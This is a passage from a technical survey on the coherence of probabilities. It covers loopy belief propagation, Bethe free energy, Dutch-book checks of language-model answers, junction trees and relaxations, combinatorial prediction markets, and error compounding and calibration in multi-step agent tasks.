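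Some of these results are limited to true-or-false variables inside the loop. The algorithm can put the probability of a variable attached to the loop from outside on the wrong side of one half, because it counts evidence inside the loop more often than evidence outside it. This happened in a seven-variable example from Weiss. With three or more values per variable, the algorithm may give the highest probability to the wrong value even for a variable inside the loop. A related algorithm that searches for the single most likely world has a stronger guarantee. If it converges on a graph with one loop, its answer is correct, however many values the variables have.

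### The Bethe free energy

For graphs with several loops, there is no such simple correction, but there is a general description of where belief propagation can settle. It starts from a quantity that the correct joint distribution minimises, the *free energy*:

F(p) = −Σ_factors (average of ln f_k under p) − entropy of p

The first part depends only on the tables for the variables that share a factor. The entropy depends on the probability of every world, which makes it expensive to compute. On a tree, however, the formula for joining tables lets us compute it from the small tables:

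entropy = Σ_links H(b_ij) − Σ_variables (d_i − 1) H(b_i)

where H is the entropy of a single table and d_i is the number of links that variable i has. The *Bethe free energy* uses this expression on any graph, including graphs where it is wrong. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss showed in 2000 that the points where belief propagation can come to rest, its *fixed points*, are the stationary points of the Bethe free energy. Pitkow, Ahmadian and Miller (2011), in *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities*, also cite a 2003 result by Heskes that the *stable* ones, to which the algorithm returns after a small disturbance, are local minima.

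Loops introduce two errors into this minimisation, the first of which is in the entropy. Suppose four propositions are all linked to one another, each is true half the time, and they always agree. Their real joint entropy is one bit. The Bethe expression adds one bit for each of the six links and subtracts two for each of the four propositions, giving minus two bits, although an entropy can't be negative.

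The second error is in the set of tables that the minimisation considers. These tables need only be locally consistent, and such probabilities, called *pseudomarginals*, may not belong to any joint distribution. For example, suppose each link between the three judges gives weight 9 to disagreement and 1 to agreement, with no evidence about any judge. Neutral messages pass through these links unchanged, so belief propagation settles immediately. It correctly gives each judge 0.50, but it gives each pair a 0.90 chance of differing, which is the impossible triangle. The exact probability that a given pair differs is 324 / 488 = 0.664.

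### When belief propagation converges

Convergence depends on how strong the links are and how many of them meet at each variable. If a link weights agreement over disagreement by w to 1, or the reverse, define its strength as (w − 1) / (w + 1). Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, prove that the messages converge to a single fixed point from any starting messages if, at every variable,

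(number of neighbours − 1) × (strength of the strongest link) < 1

When a change in a message passes through a link, it is multiplied by at most the link's strength, but the next variable can pass it on to all its neighbours except the one it came from. If the condition holds, the changes die out. In the triangle, each variable passes a change on to one neighbour, which gives 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the messages converge. With four fully linked propositions and the same weights, each variable passes a change on to two neighbours, which gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition doesn't guarantee convergence.

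In fact, the four-proposition graph has several fixed points. Suppose there is no evidence, so each proposition has an exact probability of 0.50. If all the messages have the same difference t, a fixed point must satisfy

t = 0.6 × 2t / (1 + t²)

so either t = 0 or t² = 0.2. At t = 0, every belief is 0.50, but this point is unstable, because a small push in either direction grows by a factor of about 1.2 each round. The other two solutions are stable and put every belief at 0.947 or at 0.053. The slightest imbalance in the starting messages therefore makes the algorithm nearly certain that all four propositions are true, or that all four are false, with no evidence for either.

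The threshold here is a strength of one half, or weights of 3 to 1. Mooij and Kappen's condition guarantees that the beliefs settle at 0.50 below this threshold. *Sufficient conditions for convergence of Loopy Belief Propagation* (Mooij, 2012) reports that improved conditions seem to be sharp when all the links favour agreement or all favour disagreement. *Loopy Belief Propagation and Gibbs Measures* (2013) relates convergence to the unwrapped graph, which is an infinite tree when the original graph has several loops. Roughly, the messages converge if the influence of the tree's far edge on its centre fades to zero as the edge gets further away. If they don't converge, more than one set of beliefs is possible on the infinite tree.

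### Marginals that belief propagation can't reach

When belief propagation gives the wrong answers, changing the weights can't always correct them. Pitkow and colleagues prove that belief propagation can't converge to some coherent sets of probabilities, whatever the weights. They call these sets "unbelievable". Their result contradicts some earlier work, which claimed that suitable weights exist for any locally consistent probabilities.

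The simplest example has four fully linked propositions, each with a probability of 0.50, where every pair agrees more than three quarters of the time. Many joint distributions have this property. Suppose every link has the same weight w. With neutral messages, belief propagation gives each pair a w / (w + 1) chance of agreeing, so getting above three quarters requires w above 3. But when w is above 3, the neutral messages are unstable, and the beliefs move toward near-certainty. The full proof, which also covers unequal weights, shows that the Bethe free energy curves downward in some direction at the target probabilities. Changing the weights tilts the surface but doesn't change its curvature, so no choice of weights can put a minimum there.

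Pitkow and colleagues generated 500 sets of correct probabilities from graphs of eight fully linked variables with random weights, and 370 of the sets were unreachable. Training the weights on these unreachable targets could leave belief propagation less accurate than using the original weights. Averaging the beliefs from many slightly different sets of weights worked much better, because an average of reachable points can be a point that no single set of weights reaches. But the training procedure needed the correct probabilities to find those weights.

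Belief propagation can therefore converge to probabilities that no joint distribution has, and it can't reach some probabilities that a joint distribution does have.

### Why it often works anyway

In his 1988 textbook, Pearl warned that messages might circulate indefinitely in a graph with loops, and that any equilibrium they reached would not be coherent. He still recommended the method, now called loopy belief propagation, as an approximation. Its most famous success came a few years later with turbo codes, which correct errors in transmitted data at close to the theoretical limit. Their decoding algorithm turned out to be equivalent to Pearl's method.

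Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, a paper originally from 1999, tested whether error-correcting codes were a special case. They compared belief propagation with exact calculations on four networks, all with many loops:

| Network | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID, layered like an image-analysis model | Random | Converged in 10.2 rounds on average |
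| toyQMR, small random networks of diseases and symptoms | Random | Converged in 8.65 rounds on average |
| ALARM, intensive-care monitoring | Real | Converged in 14.55 rounds on average |
| QMR-DT, about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings | Real | Oscillated in all four cases |

The beliefs closely matched the exact probabilities on the first three networks, but on QMR-DT nearly every belief jumped back and forth between two quite different values.

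QMR-DT's size did not cause the oscillation. Its diseases typically have a prior probability of around one in a thousand, and when Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random ones between 0 and 1, all four cases converged to accurate answers. The small networks also oscillated when given low priors. The researchers suspected that the underlying problem was unusual evidence, since several positive findings are unlikely when every disease is rare, but unusual evidence didn't cause oscillation on PYRAMID.

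Simple fixes for the oscillation didn't work either. The average of the two oscillating values was usually far from the correct probability. Blending each message with the previous one made three of the four QMR-DT cases converge, but several of the resulting beliefs were badly wrong.

Murphy and colleagues suggest using convergence as a sign that the method is suitable, because their unmodified runs were accurate whenever they converged. Convergence is useful evidence but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the four fully linked propositions above converge quickly and give 0.947 instead of 0.50. The experiments also show that small loops aren't necessarily harmful. *Belief propagation for networks with loops* (Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman, 2020), however, describes poor performance on networks with short loops as a serious shortcoming and derives a modified method for them. The two papers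 can both be right, because the error depends on how much evidence remains after passing round the loop, and hardly any remains in a short loop with weak links.

### The 500 trials of 2026

The March 2026 preprint *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* reports much stronger results for loopy belief propagation. It compares the algorithm with exact calculations on five small graphs, using 100 sets of random factors for each:

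| Graph | Variables | Loops | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 1 | 0.0021 |
| Square | 4 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Dating example | 5 | 1 | 0.0036 |
| Two loops | 4 | 2 | 0.0031 |
| Chain of rules | 6 | 1 | 0.0011 |

All 500 trials converged, and the preprint concludes that the approximation is, for practical purposes, exact on these graph structures.

Convergence is unsurprising here because four of the five graphs have only one loop. As Murphy and colleagues note, belief propagation on a single loop always converges unless all the conditional probabilities are 0 or 1. Only the 100 trials with two loops could have failed to converge.

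The errors are small because the factors in the preprint are rarely strong. All four entries of each factor are drawn independently and uniformly between 0.1 and 1, so a typical factor is about as strong as a link that weights agreement over disagreement by 1.5 to 1, a strength of 0.2. Evidence that passes through three such links keeps about 0.2³ = 0.008 of its size, compared with 0.6³ = 0.216 in the triangle with weights of 4 to 1. With weights of 1.5 to 1, A's probability in that triangle would come out as 0.803 instead of the correct 0.800.

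Fewer than 2% of the preprint's random factors are as strong as a 4-to-1 link, so fewer than one random triangle in 100,000 would have three links that strong. The trials therefore show that loopy belief propagation is accurate on small graphs with mostly weak links, as Weiss's formula predicts, but they hardly test loops of strong links. The preprint argues that typical knowledge bases have long loops and moderate factors, which would make its trials more representative, but it doesn't check this on a real one.

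### Impossible answers and double counting in language models

If a model's stated probabilities violate the cycle inequality, they are incoherent, whether or not the model produced them with anything like belief propagation. A tester who can check only some loops should start with short ones whose links are strong, because these allow the narrowest range of coherent answers.

The theorem doesn't predict how often models will give such answers. A model that considers the three judges together could easily notice that two of them must agree, but it has no chance to notice this if it answers about each pair in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar found most of the incoherence in their study under conditions like these.

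Double counting, by contrast, is only an analogy for language models. A model might reread its own written conclusion and treat it as new evidence. Copies of a model might also exchange summaries of the same report and count each summary as separate evidence. If evidence favours a claim by 4 to 1, the claim's probability should rise from 0.50 to 0.80. Counting that evidence twice would give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

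Kim and colleagues found drift when a model repeatedly answered the same question. This is at most indirect evidence of double counting, because a tendency to copy earlier letters could also cause the drift.

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* claims to prove that every transformer with sigmoid activations (a function applied inside each layer) performs one round of weighted loopy belief propagation per layer, whatever its weights. The preprint constructs the graph from the network's own weights so that the two computations match, and it describes the proof as "definitional". The claim doesn't extend to networks with the common ReLU activation, which the preprint calls only "compatible" with belief propagation. The variables in the graph are positions in the text, not propositions such as "it will rain", so even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't show whether a model's stated probability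 of rain counts the same forecast twice.

A direct test would give a model one report, record the probability it states, and then add a second report that openly relies on the first and contains nothing new. By Bayes' rule, the second report should leave the probability unchanged.

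## The cost of checking many related questions

Fifty propositions can have about a quadrillion possible worlds, too many for a tester to list when looking for a Dutch book. Some large sets of questions are still easy to check because of how the questions are linked. For others, a tester can use a check that takes less computation but misses some conflicts.

### What is provably hard

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to each of two complicated claims. If the claims can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but these add up to 1.20. A tester therefore has to work out whether both claims can be true. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) uses this example to show that looking for a Dutch book includes *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a given logical formula can be true.

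Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is *NP-complete*. This means that every coherent list has a proof of its coherence that is quick to check, but finding the proof may be very slow. A fast method for this problem would also solve satisfiability and thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

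Dudík and colleagues cite a proof that finding a Dutch book is hard even if every question is about a pair, such as "A and B" or "A and not B". In the earlier example of judges who usually vote differently, a bettor who sells a bet on each pair differing needs to know the largest number of pairs that can differ at once. For three judges the answer is two. Finding it for a hundred judges and several hundred pairs is a case of the *maximum cut* problem, which is also NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems). So even after finding a promising set of bets, a bettor may be unable to confirm that it can't lose.

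An auctioneer who matches traders' offers without risking any money has to find a combination of offers that can't lose, which amounts to a Dutch book against the traders. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) reports that this problem is also hard in general, but becomes tractable under a stronger restriction, where traders may bet only that at least one of several events will happen or that a single event won't.

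Other hardness results concern inference, where a coherent joint distribution already exists and the task is to calculate a probability from it. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A logical formula can be turned into a network by making each of its propositions true with probability one half, independently of the others, and adding a variable that is true when the formula is. That variable has a probability above zero exactly when some world makes the formula true.

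Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard too, even if the estimates may be off by any amount below 0.5. A program that could do this quickly could also be used to find a world where a given formula is true, if there is one. The program would first estimate the probability that the first proposition is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so the formula can be true with the first proposition true. Otherwise the real probability is below 1, so the formula can be true with the first proposition false. Fixing that value and repeating the step for each remaining proposition gives a world where the formula is true.

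The difficulty comes from conditioning on an event that may be very rare. Without a condition, repeatedly simulating the network gives a good estimate quickly. All these results concern the worst case, and many actual sets of questions are much easier.

The inference results suggest another way for a language model to be incoherent. Even if a model had learned a coherent joint distribution, it might be unable to calculate the answers that distribution implies, and its approximations could contradict one another.

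### Junction trees

A tester can check coherence without listing the worlds by arranging the propositions into groups that form a join tree, so that each question concerns propositions from a single group. The tester gives each group a probability table with unknown entries, then uses a linear program to look for entries that are nonnegative, add up to 1 in each table, agree wherever groups overlap and match the model's answers. Such entries exist exactly when the answers are coherent, because tables that agree on their overlaps fit a joint distribution if their groups form a join tree.

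When the tables come from a graphical model, researchers call this arrangement a *junction tree*. Belief propagation between the groups then gives exact probabilities, even if the original graph had loops.

A table for g true-or-false propositions has 2^g entries, so the largest group accounts for most of the computation. A graph's *treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest group when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. A chain of any length has a treewidth of 1, while the treewidth of a square grid equals the number of nodes along one side.

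| Arrangement | Propositions | Treewidth | Entries in the largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 900 | 1 | 4 |
| Grid, 10 by 10 | 100 | 10 | 2,048 |
| Grid, 20 by 20 | 400 | 20 | about 2.1 million |
| Grid, 30 by 30 | 900 | 30 | about 2.1 billion |

A chain is easier to check than a grid because it can be cut in two at a single proposition, and one probability then captures everything one half needs from the other. Cutting a grid down the middle leaves a column of propositions on the boundary, and the calculation has to track every combination of their values. No proposition in a grid has more than four neighbours, so having few links per proposition doesn't guarantee a low treewidth.

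*Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example with 18 related forecasting questions on environmental topics, including Arctic ice, sardine catches and invasive insects. A table of every combination of answers would need over 200 billion probabilities, but the paper's Bayesian network needs about 1,500. Each group in the network's junction tree has at most four questions.

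### Searching for the worlds that matter

An exact check may still be possible when the treewidth is high, because a small number of worlds is enough to explain any coherent list of answers. Answers about n events are a point in n-dimensional space, and they are coherent if that point is a weighted average of the marginal polytope's corners. By Carathéodory's theorem, n + 1 corners are always enough, just as any point in a triangle is a weighted average of its three corners. If a model gives coherent answers to 250 questions about 50 propositions, at most 251 of the quadrillion worlds need a positive probability. A list of those worlds and their probabilities is the short proof of coherence mentioned above.

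*Column generation* looks for these worlds without listing the rest (each world is a column in the matrix of events and worlds). It starts with a few worlds and finds the stakes that would earn the most if no others were possible. Then it searches for the world where those stakes earn the least, adds it to the list and repeats. When the stakes earn no less in any other world than in the worst one already on the list, the calculated profit is exact.

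For the three judges A, B and C, where the model gives each pair a 0.90 chance of differing, the steps are:

| World added | Best stakes against the worlds so far | Profit in those worlds | Profit in the worst world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | Sell "A and B differ" | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| A is outvoted | Sell "B and C differ" | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| B is outvoted | Half each on selling "A and C differ" and "B and C differ" | 0.40 | −0.10 |
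| C is outvoted | A third on selling each bet | 0.233 | 0.233 |

The true arbitrage profit always lies between the values in the last two columns, so a tester can stop early. If the value in the third column falls below some tolerance, the answers are close enough to coherent. If the value in the fourth column rises above zero, the bettor has a Dutch book, though perhaps not the most profitable one.

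This small example uses every distinct pattern of agreement, so column generation doesn't reduce the work. With hundreds of questions it can reduce the work enormously, but finding the worst world is still a hard problem. Column generation uses an integer-programming solver for this, which is software that searches for the best combination of yes-or-no choices and rules out large batches of combinations at once. Such solvers often work well in practice, but they can also take too long to be usable.

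### A ladder of partial checks

If exact methods are too slow, a tester can use a *relaxation*, a set that contains the marginal polytope and is easier to describe. Answers outside the relaxation are incoherent, but answers inside it may be incoherent too.

Relaxations form a hierarchy. At level 2, every pair of propositions gets a table, and the tables have to agree on single propositions and match the model's answers. At level 3, every group of three gets a table, and the tables have to agree on the pairs they share. At the last level, one table covers all the propositions and the check is exact. Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams introduced a hierarchy of this kind in 1990. Conventions for numbering the levels differ.

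Each level costs more than the one before. For 50 propositions, the numbers are:

| Level | Tables | Entries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 156,800 |
| 4 | 230,300 | about 3.7 million |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | about 68 million |

If the questions have treewidth w, a check at level w + 1 is exact, because that level includes every table in the junction tree. A tree needs only level 2 and a single loop needs level 3, however many questions they contain.

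Answers to densely linked questions can pass almost every level and still be incoherent. In the earlier example of five judges, every pair had a 2/3 chance of differing, which is impossible because at most six of the ten pairs can differ at once. But 2/3 is possible for any four of the judges, because if they always split two against two, with each split equally likely, every pair differs with probability 2/3. The tables for different groups of four also agree on the three judges they share. The answers therefore pass levels 2, 3 and 4 and fail only at level 5, where one table has to cover all five judges.

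### Bettors who can only make a few bets

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026) describes partial checks using bettors with limited abilities. A bettor at level k may bet on at most k logically linked propositions at a time. Dragonevskiy proves that the largest profit such a bettor can guarantee equals the largest violation found by checking each permitted group of k answers separately. For a fixed k, a tester can calculate this profit in time that grows polynomially with the number of propositions. The profit never falls as k increases, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit once the bettor may bet on all the propositions together.

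The theorem comes from a single-author preprint and follows quickly from known results. A bettor limited to one group can't use answers outside it, so the link between Dutch books and distance from the marginal polytope applies to each group separately. Dragonevskiy says that the geometry is standard and that only the correspondence between bettors and levels is new.

An agent can answer many questions coherently with little calculation if it treats all the basic propositions as independent or uses a network with a low treewidth. The preprint also concludes that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level, but this doesn't follow from the difficulty of checking full coherence. The hardness results concern arbitrary lists of answers, not every agent that might produce them.

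A model can also score well at low levels without giving accurate probabilities. Dragonevskiy tested small open models with groups of two or three claims, such as a claim and its negation. The median profit was 0.024 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and almost zero for two larger models from the same family. But the larger models gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, and such answers can pass many of these checks even when they are wrong. Asking about the same claim in Russian and English revealed larger conflicts, with an average profit of 0.064 for the largest model.

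### Adding questions the tester never asked

Dragonevskiy compares these limited bettors to the Sherali–Adams relaxations, but the bettors can use only the answers the model has stated. The relaxations also include tables for groups the tester never asked about, which can make them much stronger at the same level.

Suppose a model gives each of five propositions, A to E, a probability of 0.50. It also gives each neighbouring pair in the loop (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A) a 0.90 chance of differing in truth value. These answers are incoherent because they imply that 4.5 pairs differ on average, and at most four of the five can differ at once. But removing any one proposition leaves a chain whose answers are coherent, so a check of the stated answers about only four propositions cannot find the fault.

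A level 3 linear program finds it by adding unknown probabilities for A and C differing and for A and D differing. Those two extra links divide the loop into three triangles:

1. In the triangle A–B–C, the three probabilities of differing can't add up to more than 2, so A and C differ with a probability of at most 2 − 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.20.
2. The triangle A–D–E limits the probability that A and D differ to 0.20 in the same way.
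3. In the triangle A–C–D, C and D can differ only if A differs from at least one of them. The probability that C and D differ is therefore at most 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, but the model gave 0.90.

The program needs three tables of eight entries, and would need only a few more for a longer loop, but limited bettors need to bet on more answers as the loop grows. A tester with a fixed set of answers can therefore do better by adding unknowns than by checking larger groups of stated answers.

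The tester could also ask the model how likely A is to differ from C, and how likely A is to differ from D. Whatever the model answers, at least one triangle will be incoherent. The extra questions can show where the model's probabilities conflict, but the linear program can prove that there is a conflict without them.

### Prediction markets

Designers of prediction markets faced the same problem years before anyone asked language models for probabilities. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. A *combinatorial* market also sells contracts on combinations of events, such as one party winning both Ohio and Florida. There are far too many combinations for every buyer to find a seller, so a program called a *market maker* quotes prices and takes the other side of each trade. If its prices are incoherent, traders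 can make a guaranteed profit at its expense.

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposes a market maker that always has a complete joint distribution, which traders change by betting. It pays traders by the logarithmic rule that Paleka and colleagues later used to score language models, multiplied by a constant b that sets the size of the stakes. If all combinations of answers start out equally likely, the market maker's worst possible loss on n yes-or-no questions is b × n × ln 2, the same as the total for n separate markets, one per question.

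Checking many related questions together takes far more computation. Hanson estimated that storing a probability for every combination of answers would become infeasible at around thirty yes-or-no questions. He warned that using approximate prices instead could turn the market maker into a *money pump*. A trader who noticed when the approximation was too high or too low could bet against it and cover the risk with other bets at more accurate prices. Hanson conceded that such patterns might be hard to find and the profits small, and that an alert manager could limit the losses.

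One safe policy would be to accept bets only on probabilities the program could calculate exactly, but Hanson thought this could rule out most of the bets traders cared about. He also suggested running several market makers, each exact for a small set of questions, and trading between them until they agreed where they overlapped. This again gives only local consistency, so if the sets form a loop, the prices could agree on every overlap and still be impossible together. The remaining errors could lose money, but no more than the sum of each market maker's maximum loss.

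### Prices in a Bayesian network

Later designs stored the prices in a Bayesian network. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2011) discusses the American college basketball tournament, where 64 teams play 63 games, so there are 2^63 possible outcomes, or about nine quintillion. A tree-shaped network, with the final at the top and the earlier rounds below it, can represent the prices compactly.

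But every trade changes the prices, and the new prices may not fit the old network. Pennock and Xia work out which contracts are *structure-preserving*, meaning that the same network can still represent the prices after any purchase. A contract on a team winning a particular game is structure-preserving, but a contract on the winners of both semi-finals isn't. The two semi-finals are independent in the network once the champion is known, and buying this contract would link them directly.

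Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, used junction trees to calculate both the prices and how much money each trader would have in every world. The market maker needs the traders' totals to know whether they can pay if they lose. For example, a trader might pay $7 for a contract worth $10 if A happens and $3 for one worth $10 if it doesn't. The trader is certain to get $10 back, and should be able to bet with that money now. In general, the program has to find the world where the trader would have the least money, which is the same hard search as in column generation. A junction tree makes this search fast if the treewidth is low. According to Sun and colleagues, earlier systems listed every world and could handle only about 20 yes-or-no questions.

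Two real markets used these ideas, DAGGRE for geopolitical events and SciCast for science and technology. Laskey and colleagues report that their methods easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated markets with more than 10,000.

SciCast also let traders add links between questions. Each new link could raise the treewidth and slow everyone's calculations, so the system required a larger minimum bet when the resulting treewidth was higher. Removing a link is harder because the two questions must first be exactly independent given the others, and traders have no reason to adjust the probabilities that precisely. Laskey and colleagues warn that a market that only adds links will eventually become too slow to accept more, although SciCast never needed to delete any.

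### Removing the conflicts that a program can find

The market maker designed by Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock runs faster by allowing some incoherence. It prices small groups of contracts separately, then looks for violated constraints and makes trades that correct the violations. This approach is called *constraint generation* because the program adds constraints as it finds violations instead of listing every constraint in advance. It checks only a relaxation, a set of constraints looser than full coherence requires, so some Dutch books may remain.

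If a trader asks for a contract on three states at once, the market maker first creates contracts on each pair of those states, even if nobody has asked for them. Suppose a party has a 0.50 chance of winning each of three states and a 0.40 chance of winning any given pair. The probability of winning at least one of the three is

- at least 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.60, the chance of winning at least one of a particular two
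- at most 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.70, subtracting the overlap of one state with each of the other two

Without the pair contracts, any price from 0.50 to 1 would be coherent. The pair contracts add constraints, as the unasked questions do in the five-proposition loop.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on more than 300,000 probabilities that about 16,000 people had given before the 2008 American presidential election. They treated each probability as a trade made by a trader with a fixed budget. For ten states, few enough to run an exact market maker, their method clearly beat separate markets at all but the smallest budgets. It also beat the exact market maker on the Brier score and roughly matched it on the log score.

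The researchers explain that a trader with a large budget could push a price too far, and in the exact market only later traders could correct it. Their own market maker pulled the price back toward the other prices. The result therefore reflects how the two markets handled overconfident traders more than the value of exact coherence, and it doesn't show that leftover incoherence improves forecasts.

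The method also worked in a live game with play money. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2013) describes the game, which ran for seven weeks before the 2012 elections. The 437 active traders bought 514 different combinations, just over half of which had only one buyer. To support these combinations, the program kept prices for 17,222 contracts and used 20,983 constraints. It created all but 261 of the constraints when it added the contracts, and found the rest by searching for violations, only 92 of them before election night.

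For some contracts, simple constraints are enough to remove every Dutch book. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (2021) covers contracts on whether a number will fall in a given range. The market maker repeatedly divides the possible values into smaller ranges. If a range costs 0.50 but its two halves cost 0.60 together, the market maker corrects the difference. Correcting all such differences makes the prices fully coherent because the ranges form a tree.

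In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) aimed for full coherence on a much harder problem. Their program moves the prices toward the nearest coherent ones by repeatedly using an integer-programming solver to find a suitable world, much as column generation does. Exact pricing is still intractable in the worst case, but they argued that typical cases might be tractable. They tested the method on real bets from the 2010 college basketball tournament, which had 2^63 possible outcomes, and found that it was fast enough to use and improved accuracy.

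## Errors and calibration in high dimensions

Small errors in individual probabilities can produce a large error in a probability that depends on many of them. Faster computers don't solve this problem. Calibration is also harder to test when there are many variables, so researchers often test weaker forms of it.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. At 0.98 per step, the probability is 0.133.

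If the model states a probability of 0.99 for each step when the correct figure is 0.98, its calibration error on single steps is 0.01. A tester would need about 800 steps to distinguish this error from chance. But if the model multiplies its stated probabilities, it overstates its chance of completing the task by 23 percentage points.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, the limit is 34 steps at an accuracy of 0.98 per step, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. A small improvement in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when accuracy is already high.

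These figures assume that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. The paper's experiments found that language models' accuracy changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. Without these assumptions, an average accuracy of 0.99 is compatible with very different success rates:

| Pattern of errors over 100 steps | Chance of completing the task |
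|---|---|
| One step always fails and the rest always succeed | 0 |
| Errors are independent | 0.366 |
| All errors occur in the same 1% of attempts | 0.99 |

*LEAD* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy falls rapidly on long sequences of simple steps. It also describes failures like the one in the first row. A model that is consistently wrong on a single step can't complete the task, and a majority vote over repeated attempts doesn't help.

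### Adams's bound

The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability. If some premises logically imply a conclusion, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. This bound, associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, holds whether or not the errors are independent. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. With a hundred such premises, that guaranteed minimum falls to 0.

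Dragonevskiy extends the bound to answers that are only approximately coherent. Suppose each step in a chain of n inferences uses the previous conclusion and at most m further premises, each with an uncertainty of at most ε. If the model's answers violate the inequality for each step by at most δ, then

uncertainty of the final conclusion ≤ uncertainty of the starting claim + n(mε + δ)

If a chain of reasoning starts from a claim at 0.99 and adds one premise at 0.99 at each of 20 steps, the final uncertainty is at most 0.01 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.21. If the answers also violate each step's inequality by 0.01, the limit rises to 0.41. A violation of 0.01 would look negligible in a single coherence check, but at each step of the chain it raises the limit as much as another premise at 0.99 would.

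Dragonevskiy also claims that overstating the final conclusion creates a Dutch book. The inequality doesn't imply this, because it only sets a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. A conclusion can be true even if the premises are false, so a high probability for it may be coherent. Overconfidence is incoherent only if something else sets an upper bound, for example if the conclusion is the conjunction of the premises.

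### From single steps to whole tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated about the whole task. Multiplying the probabilities for the steps gives the right probability for the whole task if errors are independent. If they aren't, the paper bounds how far off the product can be in terms of how strongly the errors are correlated.

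They then found that errors at different steps were correlated in records of four models working for up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling early and late steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

Multiplication can still be useful when its assumption is only roughly true. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an agent has succeeded by splitting "the agent completed the task" into smaller claims. For a coding task, these might be that the agent fixed the bug and that it introduced no new ones. A model judges each of the smallest claims separately, using evidence from the agent's record, and the method multiplies the results.

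King and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks covering software, office systems and long tasks that require special skills. The method had the lowest calibration error and Brier score on all three. One baseline used the probability that another model assigned to the agent's final action. It looked well calibrated but was barely better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

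The result doesn't show that the smaller claims are independent. Direct estimates of agents' success are often much too high, and each extra factor can only lower the estimate, so part of the improvement may come from multiplication offsetting this overconfidence.

### Overconfidence from ignoring dependence

Approximate inference algorithms can also be overconfident if they ignore dependencies between variables. The *mean-field* approximation replaces a joint distribution with the closest one in which all the variables are independent. It measures closeness by a KL divergence that heavily penalises placing probability where the original has very little.

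Suppose the original distribution is a two-variable normal distribution with a strong positive correlation. Its probability lies along a narrow diagonal ridge. An independent distribution can't be diagonal, so the approximation shrinks to avoid spilling over the sides. *Beyond prediction* (2015) gives the variance it reports for variable k as

1 / (Σ⁻¹)_kk

where Σ is the matrix of true variances and covariances. This is the variance that would remain if all the *other* variables were known, even though they aren't. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, it equals 1 − ρ².

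If every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.9, the approximation becomes more overconfident as variables are added:

| Variables | Reported variance (correct: 1) | How often a nominal 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.147 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.111 | 49% |
| Limit for many | 0.100 | 46% |

The approximation can score well on an overall measure of quality despite this error. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) describes a case where every variance is too small by a constant factor but the error in entropy per variable can be arbitrarily small. Ignoring the correlations makes the approximation more spread out, shrinking the variances makes it less spread out, and the two effects nearly cancel. With 100 variables in the example above, the variances are about a tenth of their correct size, but the entropy per variable is only 0.03 too low.

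Mean-field can be overconfident about one quantity and underconfident about another. With two variables and a correlation of 0.9, it gives their sum a variance of 0.38 when the correct figure is 3.8, and their difference a variance of 0.38 when the correct figure is 0.2. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. Mean-field underestimates the uncertainty of the coefficients, but its predictions for a new case resembling the training data are on average less certain than they should be.

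All these results concern a particular algorithm. A language model that judged related quantities as if they were independent might be overconfident for a similar reason, but that is only an inference from theory.

### Correct means, wrong variances

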